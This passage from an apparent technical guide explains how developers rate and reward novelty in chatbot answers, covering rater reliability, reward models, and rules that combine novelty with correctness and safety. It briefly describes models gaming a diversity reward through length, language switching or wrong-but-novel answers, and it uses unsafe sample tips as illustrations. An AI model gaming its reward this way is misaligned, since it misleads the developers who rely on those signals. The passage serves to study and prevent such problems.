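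The figures for repetition are less certain than those for factual errors. The researchers labelled only about 60 answers in each style, so their percentages correspond to roughly three repetitive answers among those with no special instruction, six among the confident ones and nine among the complex ones. They also knew what they were testing for. The crowdworkers' figures use the majority label for each answer, so a repetition that only one person spotted usually did not count. This would lower their figures in every style, but it does not explain why they found less repetition in confident answers when the researchers found more.

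Carelessness doesn't seem to be the main problem. In an earlier experiment with crowdworkers recruited from the same website, Hosking and colleagues sometimes planted an answer to a different question. People rated it below the other answer in the pair more than 97% of the time. They also marked these answers as less factual, although the instructions told them to judge facts regardless of the question. Apparently an obvious fault in one respect can lower ratings in another. Repetition ratings did not change, which suggests that people can judge redundancy separately from relevance, even if they miss some of it.

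Experts are therefore worth paying for when a fault is hard to see, but they also need time and an instruction to look for it. A developer who can afford only a few experts could have them label a random sample of the answers that lay raters have already checked. The sample should include answers the lay raters didn't flag, since those are where any missed faults would be.

### Distance from training data

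Some evidence suggests that human impressions of novelty do track something measurable. Davydov, Prabhu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Generation Novelty Through the Lens of Semantic Similarity*, define the novelty of an answer y by its distance from the nearest text in the model's training data:

novelty(y) = the minimum, over all texts d in the training data, of 1 − cos(φ(y), φ(d))

Here φ turns a text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and cos is 1 when two lists point in the same direction. A paraphrase of a training text should therefore score near zero even if it shares few words with the original. In practice, Davydov and colleagues retrieve the 100 passages closest to the answer, compare them with it in finer detail, and divide the highest similarity by the typical similarity of human text that was not in the training data. A result of 1 means the answer is about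 as close to the training data as human writing is, and a lower result means it is more novel.

A test of the measure against human judgment used 149 questions that two versions of a small model, SmolLM2, had both answered correctly: the base model and a version trained to follow instructions. Without knowing which version wrote which answer, a person chose the more novel or creative answer to each question. The choice matched the measure in 83% of cases, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

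This is encouraging, but there was only one labeler, and a second might have chosen differently. Davydov and colleagues also picked two models that they expected to differ greatly in novelty, which makes agreement easier. The comparison did not control for length or detail, so a labeler who preferred elaborate answers would often have agreed with the measure. When asked what happens if you swallow gum, the first version answered in one short sentence that it was not harmful and got a similarity of 4.88. The second warned of a blockage, added advice for people with digestive conditions, and got 0.51, but its warning is hard to reconcile with the reference answer, which is that gum passes through the digestive system.

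Other distance measures match human ratings less closely. Domanti and colleagues cite earlier work on unusual uses of objects, in which the distance in meaning between the object and the suggested use correlated with human ratings at only 0.20. Models fine-tuned on human ratings reached 0.81, but they may also have learned the raters' biases.

Distance also can't distinguish a new idea from nonsense, as Davydov and colleagues acknowledge. They read 50 unprompted texts from each of four models and judged up to 16% of a model's texts incoherent, though removing these did not change their main results. The measure is best used alongside human raters, since it can find a source that no rater has read, while a rater can reject an answer that makes no sense. An expert could then read the answers that the measure and the raters score differently. The main obstacle is access to the full training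 data, which the method needs. Preparing that data took thousands of hours of computing time even for these small models. A developer without it could measure distance from a smaller collection, such as the chatbot's own earlier answers.

### A planted-item test

Developers can measure how often their raters make these mistakes by hiding items with known answers among the ordinary ones. The misplaced answers that Hosking and colleagues used are too easy for this purpose, because raters can spot them and still miss subtler faults. The table gives harder items for the sample form on saving fuel.

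| Planted item | How to make it | Correct result |
|---|---|---|
| Known copy | Take the advice in a published motoring guide and give it new terms and a new structure. | A novelty score of 1, if the guide is in the comparison set |
| Reworded duplicate | Rewrite one of the five comparison answers, changing the wording, order and format. | A novelty score of 1 |
| Answer padded with repetition | Add a closing summary that restates every tip. | "Heavy" for redundancy, with no change in depth |
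| Answer padded with detail | Describe at length how to follow each tip, without adding reasons. | The same depth score as the short version |
| Confident rewrite | Make the tone more assertive and leave the content alone. | The same scores as the original |

The first item needs its condition because the sample form defines novelty relative to five answers from the current chatbot, so a tip copied from a guide deserves a high score if none of the five mentions it. A developer who wants to catch copying from published sources has to add those sources to the comparison set or give raters time to search. A second person should also check each planted item, because rewriting can accidentally add a new idea or lose an old one.

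The copies and duplicates need controls, meaning answers that contain a new suggestion and have been rewritten in the same way. Without controls, a rater who gave every answer a 1 for novelty would appear to catch every copy. Suppose raters give a 1 to 42 of 60 copies and 12 of 60 controls. They catch 70% of the copies, with a margin of error of about 12 percentage points, and have a false-alarm rate of 20%. If a quarter of the chatbot's answers are copies, then 7.5 copies and 60 new answers pass out of every 100, so about 11% of the answers that pass are copies. If the false-alarm rate were also 70%, the ratings would provide no information about copying.

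To test whether padding or tone affects the ratings, the developer should show the original response to one group of raters and the altered version to another, then compare the average scores. If padding raises the average depth score from 2.0 to 2.6, raters are giving 0.6 points for length alone. The groups need to be separate because anyone who saw both versions would probably guess the purpose of the test.

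The developer should mix the planted items into the normal work, at perhaps one in every 10 or 20 answers, and add new ones as raters learn to recognise the old. It should report the results separately for each kind of item, and for experts and lay raters. Telling half the raters that some answers are copies would also show how much suspicion helps and how many false alarms it causes. The catch rate probably overstates how well raters detect real copies, because a planted copy has one source while a real one may combine several. If raters still catch few planted copies, the developer should improve the comparison set and run the test again.

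## Turning the ratings into a reward model

Raters can score a few thousand answers, but training a chatbot may require scores for hundreds of thousands, so developers train a reward model to score the rest. They usually start with a language model and replace its final layer, which predicts the next word, with a small layer that outputs a number. Before fitting the model to ratings of novelty, depth and redundancy, they have to decide how many numbers it should output, what those numbers should predict, and whether it should read one answer at a time or several together.

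### One score or several

Suppose a chatbot's advice on saving fuel explains why short trips waste it, a point missing from all the comparison answers, but then repeats everything in a closing summary. A rater who gives one overall score might give this answer a 3 out of 5, and might also give a 3 to a competent list of the usual tips. A reward model fitted to these scores can't separate the value of the new explanation from the fault of the repetition.

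A reward model with a separate output for each quality can learn from answers that were rated on only some of them. Its last layer returns three scores, for novelty, redundancy and depth, and each has its own error term in training, such as the squared difference between the predicted and actual depth scores. If raters judged an answer only for redundancy, training on that answer uses only the redundancy term. The developer can also change the weight on novelty later without collecting new ratings. When raters give a single overall score instead, they choose the weights themselves, and different raters probably choose different ones.

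One quality can improve while another gets worse. Singh and colleagues compared 180 pairs of stories that met the same share of the user's requirements. AI judges scored the stories written from gradually revealed instructions 0.24 points lower on structure but 0.36 points higher on originality. The average of all five quality scores was about 0.10 points higher for the gradual instructions, so the average alone would have hidden the loss of structure.

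Having a separate output for each quality helps only if the raters judged the qualities separately instead of giving fluent answers high marks for everything. A developer can check this by testing the finished reward model on deliberately altered responses. For example, adding a repetitive closing summary should change the redundancy output but not the depth output.

### Averages and noisy ratings

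Most reward models predict an average rating. When only a few people have rated an answer, an extreme average is often partly luck. Kelley's formula, a standard correction in psychological testing, shrinks each rating toward the mean of all the answers:

estimate = mean + reliability × (rating − mean)

The three volunteers in Singh and colleagues' study gave stories an average of about 3.2 for originality, and the average of their three scores had a reliability of about 0.10. If all three gave a story a 5, the best estimate of its score from a very large panel would be 3.2 + 0.10 × 1.8, or 3.38. If the reliability were 0.43, as it was for structure, the estimate would be 3.97.

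Shrinking every rating by the same factor keeps the answers in the same order, but averages from fewer raters should shrink more, which can change the order. Suppose one person gives an answer a 5, while ten people give another an average of 4.5. If a single rater has a reliability of 0.20, the estimates are 3.56 and 4.13, so the second answer is probably better. Shrinking also matters when a developer adds scores for several qualities together, because noise in the originality scores could otherwise outweigh real differences in depth.

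A developer should shrink ratings toward the mean when using them directly in a decision, such as which of two answers to label as preferred, but doesn't need to before fitting a reward model by squared error. The model can't predict random noise from the text, so with enough data its predictions are already closer to the mean than the raw ratings are. Shrinking the ratings first would make the predictions vary too little.

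A preference pair made from noisy ratings may be untrustworthy even when the ratings are far apart. If scores are normally distributed and two answers' ratings differ by two standard deviations, the higher-rated answer is actually better about 68% of the time when the ratings have a reliability of 0.10, and about 89% of the time at 0.43.

### Keeping the spread of opinion

Averaging can also give the same score to the surreal joke that splits raters in half and the joke everyone finds passable. The developer could instead train the reward model to predict the share of raters who would give each of the five scores, then reward the predicted share of 4s and 5s. That share is 50% for the surreal joke and zero for the passable one.

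For comparisons, the share p of raters who prefer answer A can replace the usual win-or-lose label. With d as the difference between the two rewards, r(x, A) − r(x, B), the loss for the pair becomes

−[p · log σ(d) + (1 − p) · log σ(−d)]

In the earlier example of 12 votes to 8 with five ties, p is 0.58, and the loss is lowest when d is log(0.58/0.42), or about 0.32. A single vote for A would make p equal to 1, and fitting that pair alone would push d up without limit. Opposite votes on similar pairs would limit d, so the model can still learn roughly how divided people are from a large dataset of single votes.

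Modelling the spread of ratings is most useful when a project has many raters per answer, like the 25 that Jiang and colleagues used. With only three raters, one person's mistake can look like a minority preference.

### Comparing answers with each other

An ordinary reward model scores an answer using only the prompt and that answer. That is enough to judge depth and repetition within the answer, and a developer can add the earlier turns to catch repetition across a conversation. But novelty depends on the chatbot's other answers, which change during training. Suppose raters gave the tip about combining errands high novelty scores because the chatbot rarely mentioned it. A reward model that is given one answer at a time will keep rewarding the tip even after training has put it in every answer, whereas a score based on the chatbot's current answers will fall as the tip becomes more common.

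In NoveltyBench, Zhang and colleagues used 1,000 of their 1,100 labelled pairs to fine-tune DeBERTa, a fairly small language model, to predict whether two answers to the same prompt are functionally equivalent. DeBERTa did better than measures of word overlap and fine-tuned versions of two OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o mini.

The main text gives the classifier's accuracy on the other 100 pairs as 79%, but an appendix gives it as 71%. Both give an F1 score of 0.811. F1 is 2c/(2c + e), where c is the number of pairs of the target kind that the classifier correctly identified and e is its total number of errors. With 21 errors (79% accuracy), c = 45 gives 0.811, but with 29 errors (71%) no whole number does, so 79% is probably correct. Its margin of error is about 8 points. Zhang and colleagues don't report how often two people gave a pair the same label, so some of the classifier's errors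 may be on pairs that people would also disagree about.

Zhang and colleagues count the different answers in a sample by sorting them into groups. The first answer starts a group. The classifier compares each later answer with one randomly chosen member of every existing group. The answer joins the first group it matches, or starts a new one if it matches none. If a chatbot recommends a Toyota, then a Toyota again, then a Mazda, an error-free classifier produces two groups.

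Errors add up because later answers go through more comparisons. If the classifier were wrong 20% of the time, independently for each comparison, ten answers that all differ would form about 5.5 groups on average, and ten equivalent answers would form about two. Actual errors must be rarer or less independent, since the models on NoveltyBench averaged between 1.76 and 6.74 groups. But the count probably still understates large differences between chatbots, and a developer should test it on sets whose true number of groups is known.

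The classifier makes human judgments of redundancy usable in training by applying them to more pairs than people have time to read. Sixteen answers to each of 10,000 prompts make 1.2 million pairs. The classifier's output also provides a reward for each answer, such as the share of the other answers it differs from, as in the earlier example of the four jokes. The raters only had to decide whether one answer would add anything to another, which is more concrete than judging how original a story is. The reward measures novelty only relative to the chatbot's own answers, unless the developer adds outside texts to the comparison.

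Comparing texts in pairs may also help detect repetition across a conversation. In 2023, Finch and colleagues gave ChatGPT-3.5 whole conversations and asked whether the latest turn repeated something. It flagged 148 of the 1,634 turns, but only about 46 matched the labels of a given human rater. Its F1 score was 0.33, compared with 0.59 between two human raters. It often lost track of earlier turns. It also mistook elaboration for repetition, as when a chatbot that had said it liked cats went on to praise their soft fur. Finch and colleagues suggest comparing the new turn with each earlier part of the conversation separately. Newer models probably make fewer of these mistakes, and a developer can check this using the same labelled conversations.

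### A large set of creativity ratings

Developers don't have to collect every rating themselves. For *Creative Preference Optimization*, Ismayilzada and colleagues gathered ratings from creativity researchers around the world into a dataset called MuCE. It contains about 245,000 human-written responses, in 11 languages, to tasks such as inventing metaphors and finding unusual uses for objects. Between 2 and 75 raters scored each response for creativity.

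The researchers used a search algorithm to find the most reliable group of raters in each study and dropped the rest. They then combined the remaining raters' scores into one number from 10 to 50. Dropping whole raters is less circular than deleting individual ratings that disagree, but it can still remove people whose tastes are consistent but uncommon.

For preference training, Ismayilzada and colleagues kept only English responses on which all the raters agreed, discarded those that scored below 20, and paired responses to the same prompt with a score margin of 5. This produced 42,058 pairs. Two raters agree fully far more often than 75 do, so the filter probably favours responses that few people rated. Ismayilzada and colleagues acknowledge that it may also hide real differences of opinion. Models trained on these pairs gave the preferred response the higher implied reward in more than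 82% of validation pairs. This figure is probably too optimistic for ordinary use, because pairs with clear score gaps and unanimous raters are easier to rank than most pairs a chatbot produces.

The human ratings cover only overall creativity. For separate signals, Ismayilzada and colleagues computed four scores for each preferred response.

| Signal | How they computed it | What else can raise it |
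|---|---|---|
| Diversity | Average distance in meaning from the other preferred responses to the prompt | Going off topic |
| Novelty | How far apart in meaning the response's words are, compared with the same figure for the other preferred responses | Words that are unusually close in meaning, because a difference in either direction counts |
| Surprise | How improbable the response is under another language model | Incoherent text |
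| Quality | The score from an existing reward model | Features that the reward model overrates |

"Creative Preference Optimization" scales each of its four scores to run from 0 to 1 and uses their weighted sum to decide how much each preference pair counts in DPO. None of the four measures depth. Raters did not score novelty or surprise separately, so the MuCE dataset can't be used to check whether those two signals match human judgment. MuCE also includes tests of malevolent creativity, so a reward model trained on all of it could give a harmful idea a high score.

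A reward model trained on people's writing may also misjudge a chatbot's writing. OCSAI, the originality scorer that Domanti and colleagues tested, was trained on ratings of unusual uses for objects. Its scores correlated at 0.59 with human raters' scores on students' ideas, but at only 0.28 when the set included ChatGPT's ideas. Part of the drop may be because the raters gave almost all of ChatGPT's ideas nearly identical scores. A developer who starts from MuCE should still add ratings of the chatbot's own answers.

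### Existing reward models on open-ended answers

Jiang and colleagues tested six highly ranked reward models and two AI judges (language models that score answers according to written instructions) on open-ended requests. For 500 pairs of answers, they compared the difference between each model's two scores with the average preference of 25 people. They then repeated the test on the 60% of pairs that raters considered most similar in quality.

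| Model | Correlation, all pairs | Correlation, most similar 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B reward model | 0.40 | 0.21 |
| INF-ORM 70B | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| Skywork 27B | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| Nemotron 70B | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| Skywork 27B, version 0.2 | 0.16 | 0.03 |
| QRM 27B | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| GPT-4o as judge of overall quality | 0.24 | 0.18 |

Correlations fell on disputed pairs too. For the Tulu model, the figure was 0.17 on the 65% of pairs with the most disagreement. (The paper's text calls these Pearson correlations, but its captions call them Spearman.)

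The reward models do poorly even on the full set of pairs. Scores based only on how predictable each answer was to an ordinary language model had correlations with human preferences of between 0.31 and 0.46 across the 56 models tested. Five of the six reward models did worse than the weakest of these scores.

Jiang and colleagues interpret the lower correlations on similar and disputed answers as poorer calibration. Some of the decline would occur even if the models were just as accurate, because any correlation falls when the answers differ less. If human preferences among the similar pairs were spread half as widely as in the full set, a correlation of 0.40 would drop to about 0.22, close to the 0.21 for the Tulu model. The low correlations are still a practical problem, because a chatbot's answers to one prompt are often about equally good. A reward model that can't rank them may still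 score them differently, and training will then favour one for no good reason.

### Whether AI judges can replace raters

The reward models and judges that Jiang and colleagues tested are now old, and they scored overall quality. Singh and colleagues had much newer judges, mainly Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6-Terra, score each quality separately. The judges' scores correlated with the three volunteers' average ratings at 0.62 for craft and 0.44 for originality.

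The result for craft is better than it looks, because the volunteers' average had a reliability of only about 0.48. Even a perfect judge could be expected to reach a correlation of only about √0.48, or 0.69, with that average. For originality, the volunteers agreed so little that the correlation can't establish whether the judges were good. Across all the stories, the judges gave slightly higher originality scores to those written from gradual instructions, while the volunteers leaned towards those written from complete instructions, though their preference was not statistically significant. A chatbot trained on the judges' scores might therefore move away from what the volunteers considered original.

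Direct comparisons did not solve the problem. On 30 other pairs of stories, an AI judge and a human rater agreed only 40% of the time on which story was better written or that the two stories were tied. They agreed 63% of the time on which story followed the instructions better. Each pair had one human rater, so some of the disagreement may come from that person's taste.

AI judges may also favour machine writing. Domanti and colleagues describe the three automatic scorers' preference for ChatGPT's full answers as self-preference, but one scorer, CLAUS, comes from a different family of language models and isn't a chatbot. A preference for elaborate answers fits the results for the core ideas better than self-preference does. A developer can therefore have the judge score novelty from a one-line summary of each idea and use the full answer to score depth.

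AI judges are most useful for rating redundancy, where people agree fairly well and the developer can check the judge against their labels. Finch and colleagues paid about two cents per conversation for ChatGPT to label one type of behaviour, while human labels cost between 29 cents and $1.96. For originality, human ratings should remain the standard, even if a judge scores most of the answers. The developer should have several people rate a random sample of the chatbot's answers after each round of training, because a judge that agreed with people on the old answers may not agree with them on the new ones.

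## Combining novelty with correctness and safety

A reward model with separate outputs gives each answer several scores, but training needs a single number, so the developer has to choose a rule for combining the scores. This choice matters a lot for novelty because wrong or dangerous answers are often original.

### Five rules and four answers

Suppose a user asks how to spend less on fuel, and a reward model scores four answers from 0 (worst) to 1 (best).

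| Answer | Correctness | Safety | Novelty |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: Keep your tyres at the right pressure. | 0.9 | 1 | 0.2 |
| B: Combine your errands, because a cold engine burns more fuel. | 0.8 | 1 | 0.7 |
| C: Fill your tyres with helium to make the car lighter. | 0.3 | 1 | 1.0 |
| D: Drive close behind a lorry to cut air resistance. | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

A good rule should rank B first and A second. The next table gives the reward for each answer under five rules, with two versions of the first rule. For the gate and the filter, an answer passes if it scores at least 0.7 for correctness and at least 0.9 for safety.

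| Rule | A | B | C | D | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum, equal weights | 2.1 | 2.5 | 2.3 | 1.8 | B, C, A, D |
| Weighted sum, novelty counted twice | 2.3 | 3.2 | 3.3 | 2.7 | C, B, D, A |
| Product | 0.18 | 0.56 | 0.30 | 0.07 | B, C, A, D |
| Gate: correctness, plus novelty if the answer passes | 1.1 | 1.5 | 0.3 | 0.8 | B, A, D, C |
| Constraint: correctness plus novelty, minus a penalty for harm | 1.1 | 1.5 | 1.3 | 0.8 | B, C, A, D |
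| Filter, then rank by novelty | 0.2 | 0.7 | out | out | B, A |

With equal weights, the helium tip scores higher than the correct tip about tyre pressure. If novelty counts double, the helium tip comes first and even the dangerous advice ranks above the tyre-pressure tip. The helium tip stays below the tyre-pressure tip only if the weight on novelty is less than 0.75, and other sets of answers would need other weights. In any weighted sum, enough extra novelty can make up for some loss of correctness.

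The product puts D last, because a safety score of 0.1 removes nine-tenths of its reward. But it still ranks C above A, since C has a third of A's correctness and five times its novelty. This result depends on where the novelty scale starts. If the same judgments ran from 0.5 to 1 instead of from 0 to 1, A's product would be 0.54 and C's would still be 0.30. A product therefore needs scores with a meaningful zero, which Bradley–Terry scores lack. With a sum, shifting a scale doesn't affect the ranking, but stretching it does.

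The gate ranks A, B and C correctly, but it only withholds credit for novelty, so D keeps its 0.8 for correctness. GRPO compares each answer with others to the same prompt, so if the chatbot gave the helium tip three times and the lorry tip once, the lorry tip's reward would be 0.375 above the group's average, and training would make it more likely. A gate that checked only correctness would be worse, because D would get 1.7 and rank first. Safety therefore needs its own rule, such as giving every unsafe answer a reward of −1, which is lower than any safe answer can get.

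Constrained training maximises the other scores while keeping average harm within a limit, where harm is 1 minus the safety score. It subtracts λ times the harm from each reward, raising λ while average harm is above the limit and lowering it otherwise. For any given λ this is a weighted sum, and the table's row for λ = 1 has the same ranking as the sum with equal weights. The advantage is that the developer chooses an acceptable level of harm and training finds the weight. However, a limit on the average still allows some harmful replies. Before the penalty, D, which recommends driving behind a lorry, earns 1.7 and B earns 1.5, so with a limit of 0.01 on average harm, the best policy would give D in about 1.1% of its replies, the most the limit allows.

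Filtering removes C and D, however novel they are. Its disadvantage is that it treats an answer just below a threshold the same as a terrible one.

### Sums against products

Li and colleagues multiply each answer's quality reward by its diversity value. They also tried adding the two after rescaling both to have the same average and spread. The table shows their results for Llama 3.1 8B. In AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, GPT-4o compares the model's answers with another model's. The last column shows the number of different answers on NoveltyBench.

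| Reward | AlpacaEval wins | Arena-Hard wins, creative writing | Arena-Hard wins, hard prompts | Different answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality only | 48.7% | 61.1% | 33.9% | 2.08 |
| Sum | 53.2% | 69.2% | 32.7% | 5.23 |
| Product | 55.2% | 68.8% | 31.1% | 5.49 |

The sum and the product gave similar results. Both produced far more varied responses than training on quality alone, and their Arena-Hard scores differed by no more than the margins of error of two to four points. Both did slightly worse than quality alone on hard prompts, though these margins overlap too. Li and colleagues prefer the product because it has no weights to tune and doesn't require matching scales.

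GX-Chen, Anand and colleagues (2026), in *Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning*, point out a weakness of multiplying correctness by novelty. They simulated policies that choose between two right answers, each worth 1, and a wrong answer worth 0, and multiplied each answer's reward by the share of the other sampled answers that differed from it. A policy that gives one particular right answer with probability p, and otherwise the wrong one, scores p(1 − p) on average. The product therefore ranks a policy that is wrong half the time, which scores 0.25, above one that is right 95% of the time, which scores only about 0.05.

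This matters less for training than it might seem. The wrong answer's reward is 0 however unusual it is, which is never above the group's average, so GRPO never rewards the model for giving it. GX-Chen and colleagues consider it a flaw that standard training ignores how changing one answer's probability affects the diversity of the others. In this example the omission is useful, because the full calculation would push a policy that is nearly always right towards more wrong answers. The risk returns when correctness is a graded score, as with the helium tip, or when a developer uses the product to choose between finished models.

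Some methods multiply the average reward of a group of sampled answers by the group's diversity. A wrong answer can then be rewarded for making the group more varied. GX-Chen and colleagues found that the policy that scores highest under such a rule gives some wrong answers. In their example with four samples per prompt, that policy is wrong about 9% of the time.

A sum avoids these problems only if the weight on diversity is small enough. Suppose the reward is correctness plus w times the share of other answers that differ. A policy that always gives the same right answer scores 1, and one that gives the wrong answer half the time scores 0.5 + 0.5w. The sum ranks the two correctly if w is below 1. Above that, the highest-scoring policy gives wrong answers 17% of the time at w = 2 and 30% at w = 10. The limit of 1 is specific to this example, and a developer using a different measure of diversity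 would have to find the limit by experiment.

### A gate on quality

*Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) shows what happens when the weight in a sum is too large, and tests a gate as the alternative. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B to play six numbered roles, using instructions such as "You are role 3". In varied mode, the model answers a prompt once in each role. In ordinary mode, it answers without a role. During training, each answer y_i to a prompt x gets the reward

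r_i = λ_q · r_qual(x, y_i) + λ_d · g(x, y_i) · d(y_i) + penalties

The quality reward, r_qual, comes from an existing reward model's score, s_i. To decide what counts as good enough for a particular prompt, the researchers first scored five answers from the untrained model. They set the threshold at

τ = s_min + a · (s_max − s_mean)

where s_min, s_mean and s_max are the lowest, average and highest of the five scores, and a controls how strict the threshold is. If the scores are 2, 4, 5, 6 and 8 and a is 0.5, then τ is 2 + 0.5 · 3, or 3.5. The quality reward is μ · tanh((s_i − τ)/σ), where σ sets how quickly the reward changes near the threshold. It is negative below the threshold and positive above it, and it always stays between −μ and μ.

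The gate, g, is 1 if s_i is at least τ and 0 otherwise. The diversity score, d, is the distance in meaning to the most similar of the other five answers, scaled from 0 to 1. Using the nearest answer prevents two near-copies from getting credit for differing from the other four. The penalties apply to answers that are too long, switch language, or have faulty formatting, because a model might use these to game the diversity score.

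Setting the threshold separately for each prompt is sensible, because reward models score some kinds of prompt lower than others. But the formula starts from the worst of five answers, so one bad answer can greatly lower the threshold. If the scores were 2, 7, 7.5, 8 and 8.5, the average would be 6.6 and the threshold with a = 0.5 would be 2.95. An answer scoring 3 would pass, although four of the five ordinary answers scored at least 7. A developer could avoid this by using the median score instead of the worst.

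The researchers compared the gate with sums that used different weights on diversity. Accuracy in the table is the average over seven standard tests, and diversity is the average distance in meaning between answers to open-ended prompts.

| Reward | Accuracy, ordinary mode | Accuracy, varied mode | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality only | 63.2% | 61.8% | 0.13 |
| Sum, diversity weight 1 | 67.4% | 68.0% | 0.20 |
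| Sum, diversity weight 10 | 64.5% | 5.7% | 0.98 |
| Sum, diversity weight 100 | 61.6% | 5.4% | 0.97 |
| Gate, diversity weight 100 | 73.2% | 71.6% | 0.26 |

At weights of 10 and 100, the sums made the model useless in varied mode. One of the seven tests consists of yes-or-no questions, so a model that guessed on that test and scored zero on the other six would still average about 7%. The very high diversity of these models therefore comes mostly from bad answers. The gated model kept its accuracy at a weight of 100, which supports the researchers' claim that a gate makes the weight easier to set.

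The size of the gate's advantage over the sum with a weight of 1 is less certain. The gated model's accuracy in ordinary mode is 73.2% in both this comparison and the main results, but its diversity is 0.26 in this comparison and 0.48 in the main results. The main model had four passes through the training data and the models in this comparison had two, so the table may combine figures from two versions of the gated model.

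A gate with such a large diversity weight also gives the model little reward for improving an answer's quality beyond the pass mark. If μ is 1, improving an answer from barely acceptable to excellent adds less than 1 to its reward, while increasing its distance from the nearest answer from 0.05 to 0.10 adds 5. The gate is also only as reliable as the reward model's score, which measures overall quality. If that model gives the lorry tip a high score, the tip gets full credit for being different. *Forty Shades of Blue* acknowledges that more varied output could be misleading or unsafe and suggests adding safeguards for fields such as medicine and law.

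### Credit for correct answers only

In mathematics, a program can check the final answer, so the novelty bonus can be limited to correct solutions. *Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives each correct solution a reward of 1 plus a bonus for differing from the other solutions to the same problem. Wrong solutions get 0 and no bonus. One version of the bonus measures differences in wording, and another measures the share of a solution's formulas that appear in no other solution. The method also caps the bonus and reduces its weight during training, so that the model explores early and later concentrates on what works.

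They compared this rule with three others, which gave the bonus to all solutions, to wrong solutions only, or to all solutions with a penalty for length. Without the length penalty, both alternatives sharply reduced test accuracy and made the solutions extremely long, because longer text had more ways to be different. Penalising length made the solutions shorter but did not restore accuracy. Accuracy probably fell because, on a hard problem, a model can earn the bonus for being different much more easily than the reward for being right, with or without a length penalty.

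Hu and colleagues also present a proof that their bonus cannot change which policies are best, but the proof does not hold for the bonus they use. The original reward scores two correct solutions equally, while the new reward scores the more unusual one higher. The standard theorem behind the proof requires the bonus to cancel out by the end of an answer, but here the bonus for the finished answer's diversity remains. The evidence for restricting the bonus to correct solutions therefore comes from the experiment.

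Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Patch the Distribution Mismatch*, use a stricter gate when training a model to rewrite worked solutions. A program checks the final answer, and if it is correct, a language model checks the reasoning. A rewrite that fails either check gets a total reward of 0. They measure diversity only among the rewrites that pass, so a correct rewrite gets no credit for differing from a wrong one. Each passing rewrite gets a diversity reward equal to the amount it raises the average distance in meaning between passing rewrites, or 0 if it lowers that average. Suppose two passing rewrites are identical and a third is at a distance of 0.4 from both. The average distance is 0.27 with all three, 0 without the third, and 0.4 without one of the duplicates. The third rewrite therefore gets 0.27 and the duplicates get 0.

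Under such a gate, when every answer in a group fails, the rewards don't show which one came closest. The gate in *Forty Shades of Blue* avoids this by still giving better failures a higher reward for quality. But this partial credit also rewards the lorry tip when the other answers in its group are worse. A reasonable compromise is to give partial credit for near misses on correctness, but none for answers that fail on safety.

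### Safety as a filter

Google's LaMDA filtered and then ranked its replies when answering users. It generated several candidate replies, and the same model predicted how raters would label each one. It discarded those with a predicted safety score below a threshold and sent the user the remaining reply with the highest value of

3 · P(sensible) + P(specific) + P(interesting)

Thoppilan and colleagues chose these weights because they worked well on all their measures. A dull reply with probabilities of 0.95, 0.4 and 0.1 scores 3.35, while a witty one with 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 scores 3.7. LaMDA would therefore send the witty reply even though it is less likely to make sense. But wit does not help an unsafe reply pass the safety filter.

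The safety labels came from a separate set of 8,000 conversations, including some where people deliberately tried to get the model to break its rules. A reply counted as safe if, for each safety rule, at least two of three raters said it did not break that rule. Thoppilan and colleagues also used the predicted labels to select training examples, cutting 2.5 million turns of dialogue to 800,000 that were safe, sensible, specific and interesting.

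Raters judged 92.3% of the finished system's replies sensible. They also rated its replies interesting more often than crowdworkers' replies, although the crowdworkers had little incentive to be interesting. Safety improved considerably but stayed below the crowdworkers' level. Thoppilan and colleagues did not test the filter against a single weighted sum, so these results don't show how much the choice of rule contributed.

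LaMDA's ranking formula has no term for factual accuracy. The model learned to look up claims with a search tool at a separate stage. Even so, known sources supported only 73.2% of its replies that made claims about the outside world. A project that rewards novelty would probably need to filter for accuracy as well.

Filtering replies also leaves the model unchanged. If training has taught a chatbot to give dangerous advice because the advice is novel, the filter has to catch every instance. Developers should therefore penalise unsafe answers during training and keep the filter as a second check.

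### Safety as a limit

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) made safety a constraint during training. Raters compared answers for helpfulness and harmlessness separately, and the researchers fitted a reward model to the first set of judgments and a cost model to the second. The raters also labelled each answer as safe or unsafe, which gave the cost model a meaningful zero: answers above it are predicted to be unsafe. Training maximises

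average reward − λ · (average cost − limit)

and adjusts λ as it goes. A project on novelty could include novelty in the reward without letting it affect the cost. If a stronger novelty reward made unsafe answers more common, λ would rise automatically, while a developer using a fixed sum would have to notice the problem and change the weight.

The weakness is again that the limit applies to an average, so a chatbot could offset dangerous answers to a few requests by refusing many harmless ones. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2024) calls this safety compensation. It penalises violations on each prompt separately, so caution on one prompt can't offset harm on another. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues, 2025) addresses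 uncertainty in the average itself. It trains against a pessimistic estimate of average harm, then tests whether the finished model meets the limit with high confidence.

None of these three projects rewarded novelty. Doing so could make the cost model less reliable, because the model learns from examples of harm and a novelty reward encourages answers unlike any in its training data. If people had never labelled advice about driving close behind lorries, the model might give it a low cost. The developer would have to keep labelling the chatbot's newest answers for harm, as with the ratings of originality.

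### When the threshold is wrong

Every gate and filter rejects some good answers and accepts some bad ones, and both errors are probably more common among novel answers. A rater who has never heard that short trips waste fuel may mark the claim as wrong. A reward model that has learned typicality bias will give unfamiliar text a lower quality score.

Suppose 90 of 100 familiar answers are correct, compared with 40 of 100 novel ones. The check accepts 95% of the correct familiar answers, 70% of the correct novel answers and 10% of all wrong answers. About 86 correct familiar answers and one wrong one pass, so about 1% of the familiar answers that pass are wrong. Among the novel answers, 28 correct ones and six wrong ones pass, so about 18% of those that pass are wrong. The check also rejects 12 correct novel answers. A stricter threshold might accept only half of the correct novel answers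 and 3% of the wrong ones. Only about 8% of the novel answers that pass would then be wrong, but the chatbot would get no credit for half of its correct novel answers. Most of this can't be seen in an overall accuracy figure, so the developer should measure separately how often the check accepts wrong novel answers and how often it rejects correct ones.

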